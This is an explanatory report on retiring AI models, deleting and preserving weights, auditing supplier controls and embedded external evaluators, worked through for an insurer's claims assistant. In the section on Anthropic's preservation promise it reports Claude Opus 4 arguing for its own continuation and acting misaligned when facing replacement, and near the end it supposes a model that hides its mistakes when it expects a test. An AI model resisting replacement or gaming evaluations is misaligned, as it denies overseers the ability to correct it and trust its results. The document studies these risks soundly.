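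After Anthropic or OpenAI retires a model, requests to it return an error. AWS warns that migration "will not happen automatically". Microsoft replaces some retiring models itself, so an application may keep working but use a model that the application's owner has never tested.

This happened to customers with Standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions on Azure. When Microsoft retired the versions on 31 March 2026, it moved these deployments to GPT-5.1, which hadn't been available as a Standard deployment anywhere until then. Microsoft added it during the upgrade in the eight regions that had offered the old versions, including one in Sweden.

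A customer in the Swedish region could test GPT-5.1 beforehand on a global deployment, which may process data outside Sweden, but not under the regional arrangement it would later use. So an insurer that had promised to process medical letters in Sweden would have had to test with invented letters.

Customers can choose among three settings for these deployments:

- `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` upgrades the deployment when Microsoft selects a new default version, which may be well before the old one retires.
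- `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` keeps the old version until retirement and then upgrades it.
- `NoAutoUpgrade` never upgrades it, so the deployment stops working at retirement.

"Provisioned" deployments, for which the customer reserves capacity, never upgrade automatically. Their owners have to migrate them before the date.

The claims assistant should use `NoAutoUpgrade`. The handlers will notice at once if the assistant fails and can read the files themselves, but they may not notice for weeks if a new model omits "suspected" from more summaries. `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` is the safer last resort for a service whose users have no alternative, such as an interpreting tool in an emergency ward, because a slightly worse translation is probably better than none.

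An application may stop working when its model is replaced automatically. The new model may reject requests written for the old one, as Opus 5.5 does, or behave differently enough to break the application. Digital Matters warns that GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's replacement for GPT-4o, reasons before answering by default, which can slow answers, raise costs and break older code that lets the model call other programs.

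The insurer could also set its own replacement rule. If the main model returns an error, the application switches to a second model that has already passed the tests, and the screen shows the handler which model wrote the summary. This keeps the assistant available without letting the operator choose the replacement.

### What happens to fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model depends on its base model, so the insurer can't simply attach its old adapter to a newer model. It has to fine-tune the newer model, and the operator may no longer offer fine-tuning.

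OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as their base model. If the insurer fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on old claims, that version will stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Since May 2026, organisations that had never used it can't start, and from 6 January 2027, existing customers can't begin new training either. According to Digital Matters, these customers have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. The insurer would have to replace its fine-tuned model with instructions and examples in the prompt, or fine-tune another company's model.

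Microsoft retires fine-tuned models in two phases: it first stops new training and later stops serving the models customers have already trained. Its June 2026 schedule lets fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 run until 14 October 2027, a year after the base model's retirement on Azure and nine months after OpenAI's shutdown. Only existing customers can continue training after the base model retires, so an insurer that leaves OpenAI in January probably can't start again with GPT-4.1 at Microsoft.

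On Bedrock, customers can't fine-tune a model once it enters the Legacy stage. Until the base model's end date, they can keep using a version they trained earlier and create a new deployment of it that charges per request. They can't reserve new capacity for that version.

The insurer should therefore keep the training examples and test claims in a form that works with any model, since these are the parts of its investment it can take elsewhere. With open weights, it can keep the adapter and its base model together for as long as it likes, but someone then has to decide when to retire them.

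### Open weights without a deadline

An open-weight model can disappear from a hosted service while its weights remain public. On 30 September 2026, AWS moved 26 such models to the Legacy stage on Bedrock, including versions of Meta's Llama and DeepSeek-R1, with an end date of 30 March 2027. A customer that depends on one can download the same weights and run them elsewhere, but has to test the new server and its settings.

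An outside retirement notice won't stop a model that runs on the insurer's own machines, but the software around the model usually loses support while the model still works. Suppose the model works with version 3 of an inference server but not with version 4, and the server's developers stop patching version 3. When the next serious flaw appears, the insurer has to run unpatched software, write its own fix or replace the model. Writing a fix and replacing the model both take time, so the insurer should start looking for a successor when the developers announce the end of support for version 3.

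The insurer also needs to set its own date for deciding whether to retire a model. When it approves a model, it could name an employee who must review the model every six months and retire it unless there is a written reason to continue. Reasons to retire it would include loss of support for the server, a jailbreak that nobody can fix, or the departure of the last person who knows how the system works.

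Forgotten copies are harder to deal with. By the time the insurer retires the model, its files may be in container images and backups, on a developer's laptop, and in the cache of the program that downloaded them. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them (5.2.1-1), but the inventory helps only if staff have kept it up to date. The insurer can search its machines for files that match the recorded hash of the weights. It should also search by file type and size, because a compressed copy has a different hash.

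Before deleting anything, the insurer can disconnect the model for two weeks and see what stops working. This may reveal a monthly report that somebody built on the assistant and never entered in the inventory. Two weeks could miss a job that runs once a quarter, so the technician should also check the server's logs for unfamiliar programs.

### What to delete

ETSI's provision 5.5.1-2 requires a Developer or System Operator that decides to decommission a model or system to involve the Data Custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". ETSI doesn't list what to delete, but for the claims assistant it would include most of the items in this table.

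| Item | What it could expose | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Public base weights | Nothing confidential | Delete the copies, but record the version and hash |
| Fine-tuned weights and adapters | Traces of the claims used for training | Delete every copy, including backups |
| Saved prompt caches | Parts of recent prompts | Clear the memory and any files on disk |
| Embeddings | Sometimes parts of the original text | Delete them unless the successor uses the same ones |
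| Logs | Prompts, answers and staff activity | Keep what a law or dispute requires and delete the rest |
| API keys and passwords | Access to other systems | Revoke them |
| Instructions and settings | How the assistant works and which systems it reaches | Remove them from the servers and archive one copy if needed |

Attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from its embeddings, the numbers that a search tool compares, even though these look meaningless to a person. An insurer that deletes doctors' letters but keeps their embeddings may therefore still expose what the letters said.

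The insurer should first revoke the model's access to other systems, so that a forgotten copy can't keep using them. It can then set aside the records it has to keep and delete the rest. If it encrypted the disks and backups from the start, it can destroy the keys last, which makes any remaining copies unreadable. It must store the retained records under a different key so that they stay readable.

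Ordinary deletion isn't enough, because it often removes only a file's directory entry and leaves the contents on the disk until something overwrites them. Every old backup is also difficult to find and erase years later, so there is good reason to encrypt the files before anyone uses the model.

ETSI's other disposal rule, 5.5.1-1, requires a company that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data to involve the Data Custodians and securely dispose of the assets, so that security problems don't pass from one system to another. The wording is awkward because a company can't hand over a model it has already destroyed. The sensible reading is that the company should delete copies it no longer has a right to keep and remove anything the new owner shouldn't receive.

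An insurer that uses Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's API has no weights to delete when the model retires. Its own logs, embeddings and keys remain, and the old key would still work with other models. The insurer should go through the same table, skipping the first two rows.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise, made in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), also covers future models that the company uses heavily internally.

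Storing a model's weights costs little compared with offering the model to customers, because storage needs only disk space and protection, while a public service needs servers kept running to handle requests. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served, so it retires old models from the API but keeps the ability to bring them back.

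Anthropic gives four reasons for the promise. The first is that some users prefer a particular model even after a better one appears. The second is that researchers lose the ability to study and compare old models. The third is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left none, it behaved in ways that Anthropic considers misaligned. The last, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

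The research argument is the strongest, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists, and keeping the files costs little. The safety argument is plausible but less well supported. The tests are evidence that some models resist replacement, but Anthropic offers no evidence that preserving the weights makes them resist less. The welfare argument depends on unsettled questions, though an inexpensive precaution can be reasonable before they are settled.

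Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. The company acknowledges that such answers can depend on the setting and on how the model interprets the interview, so they are weak evidence of stable preferences.

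Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude chat application. API customers can request access. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company planned to publish the model's essays weekly for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them.

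Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available on request because many users and researchers find it unusually interesting, and it hasn't promised the same for other models. The insurer therefore can't assume that Opus 4.5 will remain available on request after 22 January. Even if Anthropic preserves the model, the claims department can't use it unless Anthropic lets the department send it requests.

### Disposal and preservation together

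ETSI's rules mainly protect the people whose information is in a system, and also keep security problems from spreading to the next system. Anthropic's promise protects the ability to run and study a model again. In most cases a creator can meet both aims by deleting customers' prompts and old credentials while keeping the weights in secure storage. Principle 13 of the ETSI standard has "data and model disposal" in its title, but the rule on decommissioning names only data and configuration details, so it doesn't clearly require anyone to delete the weights.

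The two aims can still conflict. Weights may contain personal information that the model memorised during training, so keeping them also retains that information. Researchers may also need the old instructions and settings to reproduce the model's behaviour, but ETSI wants these configuration details deleted. A creator could archive the details with the weights, but it should first remove passwords and anything that belongs to customers.

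Preserving a model's weights also prolongs the risk of theft. If Anthropic keeps the weights for the life of the company, it has to guard them for just as long against attackers whose tools will improve. Storing them offline would help, and is practical because a retired model doesn't have to answer requests constantly.

The insurer has less reason to preserve its own models. An adapter trained on claims files contains traces of information about other people's injuries, and few researchers will ask for it. The best reason to keep it is a possible future dispute. For example, a claimant might challenge a 2026 decision in 2029, and the insurer might want to show how the assistant had summarised the doctor's letter.

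The insurer should keep the original summary, the handler's corrections and a record of the exact model version in the claim file, and delete the adapter. Running the old model again would be poor evidence, because the same prompt can produce a different summary. Keeping these records also works for Opus 4.5, which the insurer won't be able to run in 2029 unless Anthropic has brought it back.

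## Auditing the controls

The record in a claim file shows which model version summarised one doctor's letter. If a supervisor asks whether the insurer keeps such a record for every claim, somebody has to audit the files by checking a number of them against a rule the insurer wrote down beforehand. An audit can cover the insurer's own work or, with more difficulty, the work of its suppliers.

### Objectives, controls and evidence

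A control objective is the result a company wants, such as leaving no critical flaw open on an inference server for more than two days. A control is what people or machines do to get that result. For example, an employee could read the server project's announcements every morning and install any critical fix by the next evening. Evidence is whatever lets another person confirm that this happened, such as records of when the fix was announced and when each server first reported the new version.

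A control can fail in its design or in its operation. The design is sound if following the control would achieve its objective. The control operates effectively if people followed it throughout the period under review. Having an employee read the announcements only on Mondays is a badly designed control, because a flaw published on a Tuesday waits six days. Reading them daily corrects the design, but the control still fails in operation if the employee goes on holiday for three weeks and nobody takes over.

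Many promises about AI are too vague to test in either way. The table turns three of them into controls for an insurer that runs its own open-weight model.

| Promise | Control | Owner | Deadline | Record | Failure condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We patch promptly" | Install every critical fix for the inference server | Head of infrastructure | 48 hours after the project publishes the fix | Publication time, and the version each server reports every hour | A server still reports the old version after the deadline |
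| "Humans stay in charge" | A handler compares each summary with the documents | Head of claims | Before the reply goes to the claimant | Handler's name, time and corrections, and the results of a monthly test | A reply goes out without approval, or handlers miss more than 2 of 20 planted errors |
| "We retire models safely" | Revoke the old model's keys, then delete its fine-tuned weights and embeddings | Named owner of the assistant | Keys on the day of retirement, files within 30 days | Revocation log, and a search for the files' hashes | An old key still works, or the search finds a file after 30 days |

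The second promise is the hardest to test. A log of approvals shows that a handler clicked a button, but the handler may have clicked it four seconds after opening a 30-page file, too soon to have read it. To check this, the head of claims could remove the word "suspected" from 20 summaries each month, count how many the handlers correct, and restore the word in the rest before any reply is sent.

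The patch deadline needs a rule for exceptions, since the insurer may have good reason to postpone an update that makes the summaries worse. Someone other than the head of infrastructure should approve each exception, and the auditor should count them. If 30 of 40 patches were exceptions, the 48-hour deadline has little effect in practice.

### How a SOC 2 report treats suppliers

On a rented service, the insurer can't record which version the server runs, so it usually has to read an auditor's report on the supplier. SOC 2 reports are a common kind. The State of AI explains that their criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and that an independent, licensed accounting firm does the audit. Other accountants review that firm.

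Every SOC 2 report covers security. The supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests how they operated over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists any exceptions. The insurer should ask for a Type 2 report and read the exceptions, because the overall opinion can be favourable even if some controls failed a few times.

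A model creator may have suppliers of its own, such as a cloud company that rents it machines. The creator's SOC 2 report can treat that company in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the cloud company's relevant controls and the auditor tests them, so the cloud company has to cooperate. Under the carve-out method, the report names the cloud company but leaves out its controls, listing only those the creator assumes the company operates. The creator monitors these controls, perhaps by reading the cloud company's own report, and the auditor checks that monitoring. The carve-out method is more practical with a hyperscaler, which could hardly admit a separate auditor for each customer.

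The report also lists controls that the customer must operate, known as complementary user entity controls. Typical ones are keeping API keys secret and removing the accounts of employees who leave. In giving an opinion, the auditor assumes that customers do these things, so an insurer that files the report without reading the list has not checked whether it meets that assumption.

### Where a control falls between two reports

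On the creator's own service (a), the insurer needs the creator's report on the inference server, the cloud company's report on the rented machines, and its own audit of the controls on the customer's list. The insurer may never see the cloud company's report, because cloud companies normally give their reports to their own customers.

This chain of audits can miss a stolen API key. The creator's auditor tests whether the creator can revoke a key, and the insurer's auditor tests whether the assistant logs its requests. The theft can be detected only by comparing the number of requests in that log with the number on the bill. The creator's report treats protecting the key as the customer's job, but an internal auditor who looks only at the claims assistant won't think to check the bill.

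On Bedrock (c), the AWS report covers the service. Anthropic supplies the model but doesn't operate the service, so that report may not include Anthropic's own controls. Suppose Anthropic's rule is to correct serious model faults within ten days, and AWS's rule is to install new versions according to its release schedule. Anthropic finishes a correction on day ten and puts it on its own API, and AWS installs it on Bedrock on day 40. Both companies followed their rules and both auditors are satisfied, but the insurer used the faulty model for 40 days. Neither company's control limits the 30-day delay between the two releases. The insurer can add its own control by comparing release dates on the two services and deciding how long a gap it will accept.

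If the insurer runs open weights itself (d), most of the chain disappears. A volunteer project maintaining an inference server is unlikely to pay for a SOC 2 report, so the insurer's own auditors have to test the patching. If the insurer rents the machines, the owner's report covers the building and the host system. The likely gap is the GPU driver, because the insurer may assume that the owner updates it, while the owner's report lists this among the customer's tasks.

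A supplier's audit report can also leave part of the insurer's financial year uncovered. If the audit period ends on 30 September and the financial year ends on 31 December, no auditor has tested the supplier's controls for the last three months. Suppliers often cover this gap with a "bridge letter" in which management states that nothing important has changed. The letter is useful, but no auditor has checked that statement.

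The insurer can find most of these gaps with a spreadsheet that lists the eleven controls from the matrix of responsibilities and, for each one, the report that tests its operation and the months the test covers. Where a cell is empty, the insurer has to ask the supplier, use its audit rights under DORA or run a test itself.

### What 25 patches can show

Auditors rarely check everything. Suppose the insurer installed several hundred patches in a year and 10% of them were late. An auditor picks 25 at random. Each has a 90% chance of being on time, so the chance that all 25 were is

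0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07

In about 7% of such audits, the auditor would find no late patches and might report that the control worked. If only 2% of the patches were late, the sample would miss them all about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵), and the auditor would need to sample 149 patches to have a 95% chance of finding at least one late patch.

If one of the 25 patches was late, the rate in the sample is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. The auditor should then find out why the patch was late, because a server that nobody was responsible for matters more than a typing error in one ticket.

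The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws from a complete list. A list of patch tickets leaves out every patch for which nobody opened a ticket, including all those missing from a forgotten trial server. Those are the worst cases, and no sample of tickets, however large, would reveal them. The auditor should start from the project's announcements and a scan of the insurer's machines, then look for the matching tickets.

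Since each server reports its version every hour, a script could check every patch instead of a sample. The auditor would then test the script, for example by leaving one spare machine out of date and seeing whether the script reports it.

### What the main schemes test

A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion, which readers interpret for themselves. Other schemes end in a certificate or an official authorisation, and some documents in this field only describe controls that an assessor could use.

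| Scheme or document | What an assessor would examine | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether a company manages information security systematically: it identifies risks, chooses controls and reviews them | Certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks | In use; the 2022 edition has replaced the 2013 one |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The same kind of management system, applied to developing or using AI | Certificate | In use since its publication in December 2023 |
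| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | A company's answers about the controls in the AI Controls Matrix | Public self-assessment at level 1; level 2 builds on ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Launched in October 2025 |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service's security controls, for use by US federal agencies | Authorisation | In use; a more automated route, 20x, began in 2025 |
| NIST's AI control overlays | NIST's general security controls, adapted to particular uses of AI | None; an overlay is a list of controls | Proposed in August 2025 and developed in stages |
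| ETSI TS 104 216 | Conformity with the ETSI standard EN 304 223 | None from ETSI, which does not certify products | A companion specification to the 2025 standard |

The two ISO certificates are the easiest to overrate because they cover how a company manages its risks, within a scope the company chooses. A creator could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still release a model that drops the word "suspected", as long as it had a proper process for assessing the model and handling complaints. FedRAMP tests the systems more directly, with assessors checking controls from a detailed American catalogue, but it was designed for federal agencies, so a European insurer can only reuse the results of assessments done for them.

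The State of AI explains that national accreditation bodies approve the organisations that issue ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and that FedRAMP's assessors also need accreditation. The insurer should check that a certificate shows its issuer's accreditation. It should also check that the certificate's scope names the service the insurer buys, because a certificate for a company's head office offers no assurance about its API.

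None of this helps much with the question of which model answered a request. Zhou and colleagues went through seven groups of documents clause by clause:

- the OWASP list of the ten main risks for language-model applications
- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI
- the Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy and red-teaming guide
- NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile
- ISO/IEC 42001
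- the EU AI Act
- China's generative AI rules and a related national standard

None of the frameworks that Zhou and colleagues reviewed requires providers to give customers a way to check which model answered them or whether the billed token count is correct. Several have a supply-chain security category, but it covers malicious files and components, not a provider that serves a cheaper model without telling customers. The review didn't include SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, FedRAMP or the ETSI standard, so its finding doesn't extend to them.

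SOC 2 could fill part of the gap. A provider that includes processing integrity in its report could add a control that records the hash of the weights behind each answer and reconciles the token counts with the bills. Unlike the customer, an auditor can inspect the servers. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar idea as a research problem, which is to log the model, settings and policy behind each output and disclose the logs to customers and regulators in a way that protects privacy. Until providers offer such logs, the insurer has to rely on the statistical tests described earlier.

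### The complaint about paperwork

Many engineers think, with some reason, that certification mainly measures paperwork. The audited company usually chooses the scope and pays the auditor. The auditor reads documents and samples records, so a company can pass by keeping good records of a weak control. Staff then put their effort into the records. For example, a handler who must approve 40 summaries a day learns to click through them quickly, and the log still shows that every summary was approved.

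A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows that a careful risk report can still rely on weak tests. Anthropic's internal risk report had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as of 15 July 2026. METR agreed, but thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

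Defenders of certification can reply that any later test requires some paperwork. Without recorded times for the announcement and the update, nobody could tell whether a patch was late. For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests whether controls work in practice and lists exceptions that suppliers would rather leave out. A company that can't describe how it patches its servers is also unlikely to patch them well.

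The reply justifies asking suppliers for reports, but not treating a certificate as proof of security. What an audit can show depends largely on how the company wrote each control's failure condition. If a control fails only when a form is missing, the auditor can only check paperwork, but if it fails when an old API key still works, the auditor can test it by trying the key.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

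METR's doubts came partly from the unpublished version of the risk report, which contained past examples of worrying behaviour and the monitoring system's response to them. After reading these, METR considered the monitoring weaker than the public information suggested. Its reviewers worked from documents. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, but Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted anything.

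Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced "employee-like access" for a six-person METR team. The team received company computers, desks in the office and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the team members to the resident examiners that bank supervisors place inside the largest banks.

According to 春夏冬, Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. The company explains that evaluators also work with its competitors, that leaking architectural details would be risky, and that these details are seldom needed to assess risk.

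Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions in predefined categories, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into one of them. METR may state publicly what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators are at earlier stages. At the lowest of its three levels, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

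A developer's right to redact can limit how much of an auditor's evidence readers see. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. For this assessment it could redact anything that wasn't public, which looks broader than the predefined categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

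### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

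| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block it | Two reports; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | A report, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
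| Redaction | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | The access it had and its view of the redactions | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected the conclusions |

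Of the other two organisations, METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

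The restrictions on conversations drew the sharpest criticism. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If a monitor was switched off in August, for example, an employee's account may be the only evidence of it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

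By early December, Apollo had reported that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement, since without it readers could assume that an evaluation that found nothing had looked everywhere. As a further safeguard for Transluce, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings without redactions.

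As in ordinary auditing, payment can compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, but it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work because the independent fund it would prefer doesn't exist. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. This reduces the conflict of interest, but it means donors decide how much evaluation OpenAI gets.

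### From the creator to the claims assistant

These assessments examine the creators, so the insurer can't use them as certificates for its own deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo makes this point to argue for access to AI companies, but it also applies to their customers. The insurer adds its own instructions, documents, tools and 500 claims handlers, and no evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has seen any of them.

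Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that the software around an agent's model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may miss this effect. If the insurer lets its assistant make payments, it has to test the payment limits and the approval step together with the model.

Some of the assessed controls may not exist where the insurer uses the model. For example, METR could conclude that Anthropic's staff respond well to warnings from their monitoring system. That conclusion wouldn't apply on Bedrock, where AWS reviews suspected misuse and Anthropic can't see the prompts. If the insurer runs an open-weights model on its own server, the only monitoring is whatever the insurer has built.

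The subjects differ too. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and METR's team at Anthropic has no access to customer data. An evaluator could establish that a model never tries to deceive its developers and still not know how often it reports a suspected fracture as confirmed. The insurer can still use the findings. If an evaluator reports that a model hides its mistakes when it expects a test, the insurer should mix its 400 test claims into ordinary traffic, where the model is less likely to recognise them.
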